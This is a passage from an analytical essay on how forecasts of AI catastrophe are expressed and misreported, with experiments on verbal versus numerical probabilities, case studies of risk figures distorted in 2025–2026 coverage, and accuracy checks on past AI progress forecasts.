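| Three equal steps | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two equal steps | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance scores 0.0004 if it does not happen. Rounding that forecast to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal steps, about 7%, raises the score to 0.005, nearly 13 times the original. With only two steps, the forecast becomes 25% and scores 0.0625, 156 times the original, although the forecaster was confident and right. A few questions like this can raise the mean a lot, so the median is a better guide to the typical loss.

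Rounding forecasts to ODNI's scale loses much less accuracy than rounding them to seven equal steps, because ODNI's lowest and highest ranges are narrow and superforecasters often give answers near 0% or 100%. But the scale is still too coarse to show most disagreements about AI. The tournament's median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Both would become about 3% on ODNI's scale and about 7% on a scale of seven equal steps.

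When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14% to about 7%, superforecasters' scores became 32% worse on the typical question. For forecasters as a whole, the score on the typical question improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Many ordinary forecasters' very low probabilities were therefore no better than a flat 7%, which is a reason to be careful with the difference between one person's 0.1% and another's 1%. The questions closed an average of 76 days after people forecast them, so the study can't show whether superforecasters' small numbers are equally informative about 2100.

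### Numbers, words and overconfidence

Many intelligence agencies have preferred words to numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages for likelihood. US intelligence officials had earlier said that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". One worry is that writing numbers might make analysts overconfident.

For *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked national security officials and members of the public 35 questions, most of them with known answers, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. They randomly assigned some people to answer in percentages and others to choose from seven phrases. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident, especially if they were poor at the task. A possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure will start from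 100% and come down to 90% or 95%, whereas "very likely" covers 80% to 95% on ODNI's scale.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. Almost all the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. They showed similar biases whether they answered in words or in numbers, so switching to words would not have cured the overconfidence, even if numbers make it somewhat worse. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

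These were quick answers to a survey. Friedman also cites an analysis by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports, which found the opposite problem, that the forecasts were not confident enough. Policy analysts who have time to draft a report, and colleagues to review it, may therefore make different errors from those who answer a questionnaire in half an hour.

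Friedman also found that officials were prone to false positives, meaning they gave too high a chance to statements that were not true. If people forecasting AI do the same, they will answer too high both when asked "What is the chance of a catastrophe?" and when asked "What is the chance that there is no catastrophe?" A survey could test this by randomly assigning half its respondents to each question and checking whether the two averages add up to more than 100%.

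### Probabilities of events and ranges for quantities

Economists often give a range for a quantity such as growth, while the other groups usually give a probability for an event. The two formats can express the same belief. In the Forecasting Research Institute's economic study, the economists' median 90th-percentile forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress was 7%. Someone who gives that forecast should also give a 10% chance that growth exceeds 7%, but nobody asked the economists both questions. AI Impacts asked about AI timelines in two logically equivalent formats, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the format affected the answers to all of its prediction questions.

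*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu and Ma, 2024) compares two ways of asking for forecasts, using simulations and five surveys of 1,147 people. Zhu and Ma found that asking for the values at fixed percentages identifies skilled forecasters more reliably than asking for the probabilities of fixed outcomes. One question was about the dollar's closing value against the rouble on a given day. A format that ranks forecasters well doesn't necessarily get them to express their beliefs more faithfully, and Zhu and Ma also say that the fixed-percentage format needs a clearer interface to prevent errors. Economists' ranges may therefore help identify the best forecasters among them, but they are hard to compare with another group's probability of an event.

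### One phrase and many odds

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, according to a summary quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

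Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued that analysts should use a few key phrases, each with fixed odds. In his opening example, an officer reports that an airfield exists, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that the country could turn it into a strategic base and might do so. A photograph shows the airfield, better intelligence could settle its purpose, and its future use may depend on a decision nobody has made yet. Most statements about AI catastrophe resemble the one about future use. According to the CIA's introduction to the essay, Kent's effort to put numbers on analysts' judgements did not prevail.

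David Wark then surveyed how intelligence staff understood such phrases. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, he reported general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, and much disagreement about the rest.

Vague phrases can affect serious decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the Joint Chiefs' report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". Its author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

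Official scales are supposed to prevent this, but they differ. The National Intelligence Council, part of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has published a scale with seven equal steps. The UK's Probability Yardstick uses "highly" in place of "very" and leaves gaps between its ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has another scale for its reports.

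| Scale | "Very unlikely" (UK: "highly unlikely") | "Very likely" (UK: "highly likely") |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 5–20% | 80–95% |
| National Intelligence Council | 15–28% | 72–85% |
| UK Probability Yardstick | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| IPCC | 0–10% | 90–100% |

The National Intelligence Council's range for "very unlikely" does not overlap with the IPCC's. Someone who has worked with both climate scientists and intelligence analysts could read "a catastrophe is very unlikely" as a risk of 3% or 20%, and either reading would fit an official scale.

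Readers may also confuse likelihood with confidence in the evidence, which ODNI tells its analysts to keep separate. A 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included a scale of probability terms, but its main findings used none of them. It reported the agencies' confidence instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Russia's president had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, observe that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence. An expert who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe "with low confidence" means the figure could easily change, but a reader may think the risk is even lower than 5%.

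### Printing numbers beside the words

The most thorough experiments on probability words concern the IPCC's scale. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probability that each one conveyed. The volunteers' answers differed from the panel's definitions even when they could consult the definitions.

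Budescu, Por and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* reports that people everywhere read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, one sentence described an increase in heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely", which means a probability above 90%, but most readers put it at around 70%.

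When the range appeared beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", many more readers understood them as the panel intended. For the most extreme terms, the proportion of correct readings doubled. A number in the sentence is hard to miss, but readers have to remember a separate table or look it up.

Budescu (2016) recommended that the panel adopt this format and let its authors give a narrower range where the evidence allows, such as "likely (65%–75%)". That option would matter even more for AI risk. On the panel's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything below 1%, so printing the standard range would still not distinguish 0.5% from one in a million.

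If readers pull "very likely" down towards 50%, they probably pull "very unlikely" up, so an official who describes a 2% risk of catastrophe as "very unlikely" may leave readers thinking of 20% or 30%. This is an inference from climate statements, most of which describe things that people already half expect, and readers might react differently to the idea of AI killing a billion people. A 2012 US study by Budescu, Por and Broomell found that people's readings of the panel's terms were associated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Worried and sceptical readers could similarly take different probabilities from the same sentence about AI.

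Researchers who study intelligence analysis have reached similar conclusions. Mandel and Irwin (2023) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. People who saw numbers, with or without words, interpreted the probabilities more in line with an official scale than those who saw only words. They also distinguished low probabilities from high ones more clearly and were less likely to fall back on 50%. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel built new scales from the meanings people already give to the terms. Readers understood these better than the scales used by the IPCC and by US and UK intelligence. Readers have less to learn when a scale follows ordinary usage, but such a scale can't make a single phrase precise enough for risks far below 1%.

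### Why numbers also mislead

Numbers remove the ambiguity of words, but readers can still misunderstand what the number describes. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where a majority chose that meaning. Many people in the other cities thought it meant rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day.

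The forecast "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" leaves out the reference class, the set of cases that the 30% is a percentage of. Adding "on three out of ten days like tomorrow" would supply it. For extinction there is no set of similar cases. A reader who hears "AI experts put the risk at 5%" might suppose that 5% of experts expect extinction, or that AI would kill 5% of people. Nobody seems to have measured how common these mistakes are. Writing "the typical expert thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" would prevent both.

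The format of a number also affects how large it seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "a 5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "5 in 100". This could explain part of the gap in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. If "1 in 20" feels more alarming than "5%", someone who wants to express mild concern will choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But the effect would have to be enormous to account for a drop of several hundred thousandfold, which is another reason to suspect that the examples contributed.

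The same paper recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. The superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction from AI is about 1 in 260, and the experts' 3% is about 1 in 33. A hurried reader could take the first as the greater risk because 260 is larger than 33. The two estimates are easier to compare as "4 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000".

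*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews weather experiments, including one in which people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research. In another set of experiments, people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. Whether the forecast suited the decision mattered much more than whether it used percentages or frequencies, or described the outcome positively or negatively. A minister deciding on a rule for the next five years may similarly have little use for a probability of catastrophe by 2100, even in an ideal format.

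The review's findings on numerical probabilities are fairly encouraging. Well-calibrated probabilities improved people's weather decisions and increased their trust in the forecast. Weather forecasters can earn that trust because people see the next day whether it rained.

### How numbers change decisions

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also tested how officials respond to probabilities that someone else has written. Critics of numerical estimates fear that a number looks more scientific than it is and will make leaders too ready to act. The researchers wrote fictional scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces, and gave some readers probabilities in words and others the equivalent numbers. In the hostage scenario, some read that analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected location, while others read that analysts thought it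 65% likely. Readers then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

| Readers | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 members of the public | All | −0.45 |
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| The same 208 officials | Hostage rescue, 65% version | −0.92 |
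| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue, 65% version | −0.81 |

Numbers did not make people in any group more eager to act, so the results did not support the critics' fear. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is narrower than the paper's summary suggests, because it comes almost entirely from one version of one scenario. The effect in that version is probably real, since it also appeared in a second sample. Officials' average support for delay also rose in that sample, from 3.14 to 4.11.

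The effect of the numbers is harder to explain. The climate experiments suggest that readers take "likely" to mean something closer to 50% than its official range, in which case seeing "65%" should have made the rescue look more promising. Perhaps "65%", unlike "likely", makes people think of the 35% chance that the hostages are somewhere else. The researchers considered whether numbers confused people, but readers who saw numbers were slightly more confident in their decisions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

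Whether numbers would make officials more cautious about AI depends on what counts as caution. In the hostage scenario, waiting meant not launching a raid. An official who reads that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could wait by delaying the release of a new model or by putting off a law until the evidence improves. The experiment doesn't show which the official would choose.

### Four professions and one AI figure

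No published experiment appears to have given machine learning researchers, superforecasters, economists and policy analysts the same AI risk figure and compared what they took it to mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels compare the numbers these groups state, and the climate and intelligence experiments compare how people, mostly members of the general public, read different formats.

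The closest evidence on whether professions read probabilities differently comes from national security. In Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's experiments, officials and the public generally responded to words and numbers in similar ways, although the officials were much better at estimating probabilities. Friedman found that officials were about as overconfident as online workers who took the same survey, and more overconfident than the volunteers in the forecasting tournament. Working with uncertain information for a living evidently does not give people good habits with probabilities, so there is no strong reason to expect economists or AI researchers to avoid the public's misreadings.

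Superforecasters may be an exception because they write probabilities constantly and find out how accurate they were, practice that most AI researchers and policy analysts lack. If that practice also makes them better at reading probabilities, they would be more likely than the other groups to read 0.4% as 0.4% and not as "basically zero". Policy analysts trained on ODNI's scale could make the mistake of converting a colleague's 2% into "almost no chance" and passing on the phrase. The experiments so far do not test these guesses.

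Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving members of each profession the sentence "The median expert gives a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100", with "1 in 20" replacing "5%" for some of them. They could ask each person what event they pictured and whether they thought the risk was high, then have them state their own probability in one of the two formats. Because the format and examples changed the public's answers so much, even 30 superforecasters per format would probably be enough to detect a hundredfold drop, if there is one.

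## Published risk figures that changed meaning

People who repeat a forecast usually shorten it, and the short version can describe a different event. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare the original question or statement with what others published.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first wave of its monthly panel, the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked them what percentage of panellists would choose each description in December 2030 as the closest match to reality, not how likely each one was. The average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. When the institute announced the panel in November 2025, it wrote that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

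A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out two problems with this. First, a scenario can be the closest match without having come true, since the world of 2030 might fall short of the rapid description and still resemble it more than the other two. Second, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of becoming president.

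Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability $p$. The expert also expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share $b$ to choose it even if it does not. The share they should predict is

$$\text{predicted share} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

If $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 5%, a prediction of 23% implies that $p$ is 24%. If the panel is easily impressed, with $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 20%, the same prediction implies that $p$ is about 4%. If the panel is hard to impress, with $a$ at 50% and $b$ at 5%, it implies that $p$ is 40%.

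Experts with the same beliefs could also have given different answers. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 60% chance that only 5% will, could reasonably answer 39%, the average, or 5%, the more likely result.

The writer titotal agreed with the reader, raised the error with the institute and published a full explanation of it. The institute then reworded its report and announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The two sides could settle this quickly because the question's wording was public. The institute had reported its experts' answer to one question as their answer to another, so the experts' beliefs were never in dispute.

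The mislabelled number was probably not far off. When the institute asked panellists in February 2026 for the probability itself, using similar descriptions, the median was 20% among economists and 15% among computer scientists. Despite the correction, the old reading still appears in an automated summary in the comments below the announcement, which states that experts give rapid progress "only a 23% chance".

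The announcement had also used the 23% to show that its experts expected less than AI company leaders do, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had predicted AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Other figures in the announcement support the contrast, but the 23% is a forecast of how colleagues will vote, so it cannot measure the size of the gap.

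### "Bullish" superforecasters

In February 2026 the institute published the panel's fifth wave. Panellists predicted the year in which an AI system would beat superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how accurately AI systems forecast. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on progress in automated forecasting.

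Good Judgment did not dispute the dates but objected that "bullish" suggests a high opinion of AI forecasters, when many of the people who gave early dates had written that the milestone would not mean much. They noted that the human score came from a single exercise and that AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial markets, where access to data may matter more than judgement.

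Another complaint was that the institute tests several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass by luck. If a system that is worse than superforecasters has a 1% chance of beating them in any one test, the chance of this happening at least once in a hundred independent tests is 63%. The real chance would be lower, because systems tested together answer many of the same questions, so their results are correlated.

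Good Judgment is right that an early date does not show enthusiasm. The institute's summary was less one-sided than the complaint suggests, though, because the institute wrote in the sentence before "bullish" that forecasters debate the significance of the achievement. Good Judgment also picked out a few written reasons, including one superforecaster's expectation that the last stretch would be "brutally hard" for AI, without counting how many superforecasters held each view. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer too.

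The misreading came from the word "bullish" rather than a number. "Bullish" can mean expecting something soon or thinking well of it, and the summary's dates support only the first meaning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. The early dates now look better than the late ones, but the result doesn't affect the argument over the word, since nobody had denied that the milestone might come early.

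### Hubinger's "greater than 10%"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes his reply, which repeated that AI "could kill all humans" and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

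The post was fairly precise for social media, giving an event, a cause and a period, but it left some things open. "Within the next decade" most naturally means by September 2036, although some readers will think of the 2030s. ">10%" is a minimum, so someone whose estimate was 11% and someone whose estimate was 60% could both write it. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone. According to the same report, he rated the risk from existing models as low. Ten months earlier, under the username evhub, he had described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) and explained why he was still very worried about future ones.

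Writers who repeated the figure changed nearly every part of it. Maxwell's headline turned "more than 10%" into "10%", and her first paragraph added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached. If he thinks developers have a 50% chance of finding safeguards that work perfectly, for example, then a 10% risk overall means a 20% risk without them.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported in Axios that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", a phrase that would also describe a chance of one in a billion. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the estimate's lower bound in its headline but left out the time period.

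The date also changed. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his words as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) uses the same date, and the line beneath the headline puts the odds of humans still existing by then at "almost 90 per cent". That corresponds to a risk of just over 10%, so the figure is probably Hubinger's. The date most likely came from people merging his "next decade" with Coxon's similar-sounding "end of the decade", which is about six years earlier.

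Moving the deadline from ten years out to 2030 makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger thinks the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet, so his own figure for 2030 is presumably lower still. Under the same assumption of constant yearly risk, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years.

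Sometimes the event changed too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could lose control of AI and survive, as one commenter on the structured debate had argued, so Christiano's words do not quite support the headline. He also gave no number, and "meaningful" could mean 1% or 30%.

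These changes in event, date, size or condition arose in the retelling, not from any disagreement with Hubinger. A reader who saw only the headlines could have thought several experts had made separate forecasts.

Columnists disagreed about whether Hubinger should have given a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that technical people use probabilities to express and revise degrees of belief. But he complains that most other people, including journalists, hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume that it is based on evidence. That is plausible, but Gold does not test it, and journalists that month did not all respond the same way. Scribner told readers that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened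 to people say AI will kill us*, said such warnings feed a hype cycle that helps the industry raise money.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes Samuel Marks meant by "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase from the same debate that adding a number would not make clear. AI Impacts did name one, permanent and severe disempowerment. Benthall also defines risk as analysts of natural hazards often do, as the chance of a hazard multiplied by the value exposed to it and by how vulnerable that value is. Someone who uses the word this way may hear "a 10% risk" as incomplete, while an AI researcher means it as a plain probability.

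### Amodei's 25% and the panel's 2%

That same month, the Forecasting Research Institute also compared two forecasts to show how widely estimates of AI risk vary. It wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, while experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. The 2% is the monthly panel's median forecast for the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

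The institute's link for Amodei's figure leads to an Axios story from September 2025 about his P(doom). Scribner gives his estimate as 10% to 25% and the event as "a catastrophic outcome", and Shendruk lists the same range under P(doom). Neither attaches a date. All three accounts are paraphrases, and they broadly agree on the size of the number but not on what it measures. As Scribner explains, "doom" can also mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, so "extinction" is the narrowest reading of P(doom).

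If Amodei meant extinction, his probability for the panel's event must be at least 25%, because everyone dying includes a tenth of humanity dying. The gap between him and the panel would then be even wider than the published one. If he meant any very bad result, his probability for the panel's event could be far lower than 25%. The sceptics in the structured debate gave a far higher figure when asked about a wider range of outcomes, so a broader question might also bring the panel's experts much closer to him.

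The dates are a smaller problem. "The next few decades" may run well past 2050, and using the panel's 2100 median of 5% would cut the ratio from 12.5 to 5. The comparison also sets one man's estimate against a group's median, which doesn't show how many panellists would give a figure as high as his.

Amodei probably disagrees with the typical expert, perhaps sharply, but we can't tell from the two figures by how much. Asking him the panel's question would settle it. Until someone does, writers could quote his exact words and give the date he said them.

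Scribner's Axios article included a chart of experts' estimates of the chance of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. The estimates come from the survey behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. The panel's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3%, about one-seventieth of the 21.5% in the chart. But the MIT survey sets a far lower threshold for "catastrophic" than the panel does, so an expert could give both answers without contradiction.

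### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The institute had compared Amodei with its experts to introduce a dashboard that specifies the event and date for every figure. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that AI models produce the forecasts every week. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short reason and its main sources. The four models at the launch in September 2026 were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The dashboard's headline figures are the medians of the four models' forecasts.

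| Event | Dashboard, 10 September 2026 | Panel's experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Both columns give the probability that a tenth of humanity dies, though the question wording differs slightly. The models give higher probabilities than the experts at every date. AI accounts for about 70% of the total risk by 2050 in the models' forecasts and just under half in the experts'. The models' estimates also vary, with Opus 5 giving a 1.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

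The models' forecasts put very little of the risk in the near future, with 0.01% in the next 12 months. At that yearly rate, the total by the end of 2030 would be about 0.04%, less than a tenth of the models' forecast for that period. Each model's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high if progress over the following six months was faster than the model had forecast.

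The dashboard has separate forecasts for AI-enabled disempowerment of humanity, which P(doom) combines with mass death, and for smaller incidents such as cyberattacks and epidemics. The thresholds for the smaller incidents combine deaths with illness and economic damage. At one level, for example, an event counts if it kills 100,000 people or costs $220 billion. The institute warns that the forecasts for these incidents do not measure deaths alone, but a headline writer could easily present them that way.

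*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, whereas the launch figure was 6%. Its other numbers match those at launch. The forecasts are updated weekly, so the difference might reflect an update or a slip, but readers cannot tell which because the article does not date the figures.

The dashboard defines its events precisely, but its probabilities could still be wrong. Its models come from two companies and search the same web, where they may well find the expert panel's forecasts, so agreement between the models and the experts would be weak evidence that either is right.

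### Why cases cannot give a rate

Four cases show how a figure's meaning can change, but not how often it does. People wrote about the 23% and about "bullish" because something looked wrong to them, and nobody publishes complaints about correctly copied figures. Even in the Hubinger case, Axios accurately reported the event, the period and the "over 10%", and Harford quoted the post word for word.

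Researchers could measure how often writers alter a figure by collecting every article about Hubinger's post from one month and recording the event, deadline, size and condition in each. This would not show what readers understood, since one person might remember only "10%" from an accurate article, while another might see an inaccurate headline but learn the correct claim in the third paragraph. Measuring that would take a survey of readers, similar to the experiments with climate reports.

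### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Even a figure that reaches an official unchanged may be a poor basis for a decision. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Their reason, which Shendruk quotes, is that forecasters of this risk have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. She contrasts these probabilities with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from more than a century of records, and argues that combining many baseless numbers only produces another.

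Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is hard to answer, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, but an unreliable probability can still help with some decisions. If a rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the rule would prevent 80,000 expected deaths at a probability of 0.1%, 1.6 million at the panel's 2%, and 20 million at 25%. A government willing to pay for the rule to prevent 80,000 expected deaths doesn't need to decide which of these probabilities is right, but one considering a halt to AI development, which would cost far more, does. If the true probability were as low as the public's answers in the odds format, around one in 30 million, the rule would prevent only two or three expected deaths. The objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies, and against anyone who can't rule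 out the lowest estimates.

Some arguments depend on how much an action would reduce a risk rather than on how large the risk is. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. His total implies that 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, and on that reading the total is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or 25%. If a reader took 0.1% to mean a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected number of lives saved from a 2% risk would be about 160,000. A reduction like this is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

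Harford doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start the conversation. He argues that people make predictions for small talk, for attention and to build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate prediction may not be enough. He retells the story of a mainframe computer company that forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether mainframes or laptops would supply it, so its strategy could have been wrong even if the forecast was perfect. An official who has a good estimate of P(doom) but no idea how the disaster would happen is in much the same position.

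Karger had replied to this kind of doubt two years earlier, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Debates in Congress about AI already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, he said, but hardly anyone states the probability they are starting from. Published figures let people say they are more or less worried than the experts, and explain why. He compared them with surveys of expected inflation, which have run since the 1960s. The comparison makes extinction forecasts seem easier to check than they are, because statisticians measure inflation every month and economists can see which forecasters were wrong. It is a better argument for asking the same question repeatedly to show how opinions change.

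Karger and Harford are closer than they first appear, since neither wants the number without the reasons. Karger conceded that a policymaker will find it harder to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online than on analysts who can explain the mechanisms. He also accepted that there is less evidence so far that such subjective forecasts are useful than there is for weather forecasts. They differ over whether stating the number first helps or gets in the way, and no study of actual policy debates has tested that.

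If people at AI companies warned the public without numbers, as Gold proposes, their wording would be even vaguer. "Non-zero chance" and "meaningful risk" appeared in the coverage that September. In the experiments on intelligence and climate reports, people agreed less about what such phrases meant than about what figures meant.

Governments can partly prepare for AI risks without estimating a probability. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can estimate what a specified disaster would cost even if they disagree about how likely it is. But deciding how much to spend on preventing it requires a view of its likelihood, and a government that spends nothing is also acting on such a view, even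 if it never states a probability.

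## Forecasts checked against what happened

People who forecast AI disasters have also forecast test scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs. Many of those results are now in, and comparing them with the forecasts shows which groups misjudged AI progress and by how much. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way.

### The tournament's first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

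The two groups had similar totals but made different mistakes. Both expected less progress on AI than occurred, but the experts came closer. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
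| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio measures how strongly one outcome favours the experts. The product of the four ratios is about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably explains all four, so together they may be little stronger evidence than a single ratio of two to four.

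On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate. Experts may simply tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to be the field that advanced quickly.

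Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. A rule that always predicts no change would be right about catastrophes until the first one happened, so its success is no reason to trust it about extinction. But participants easily outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, and taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

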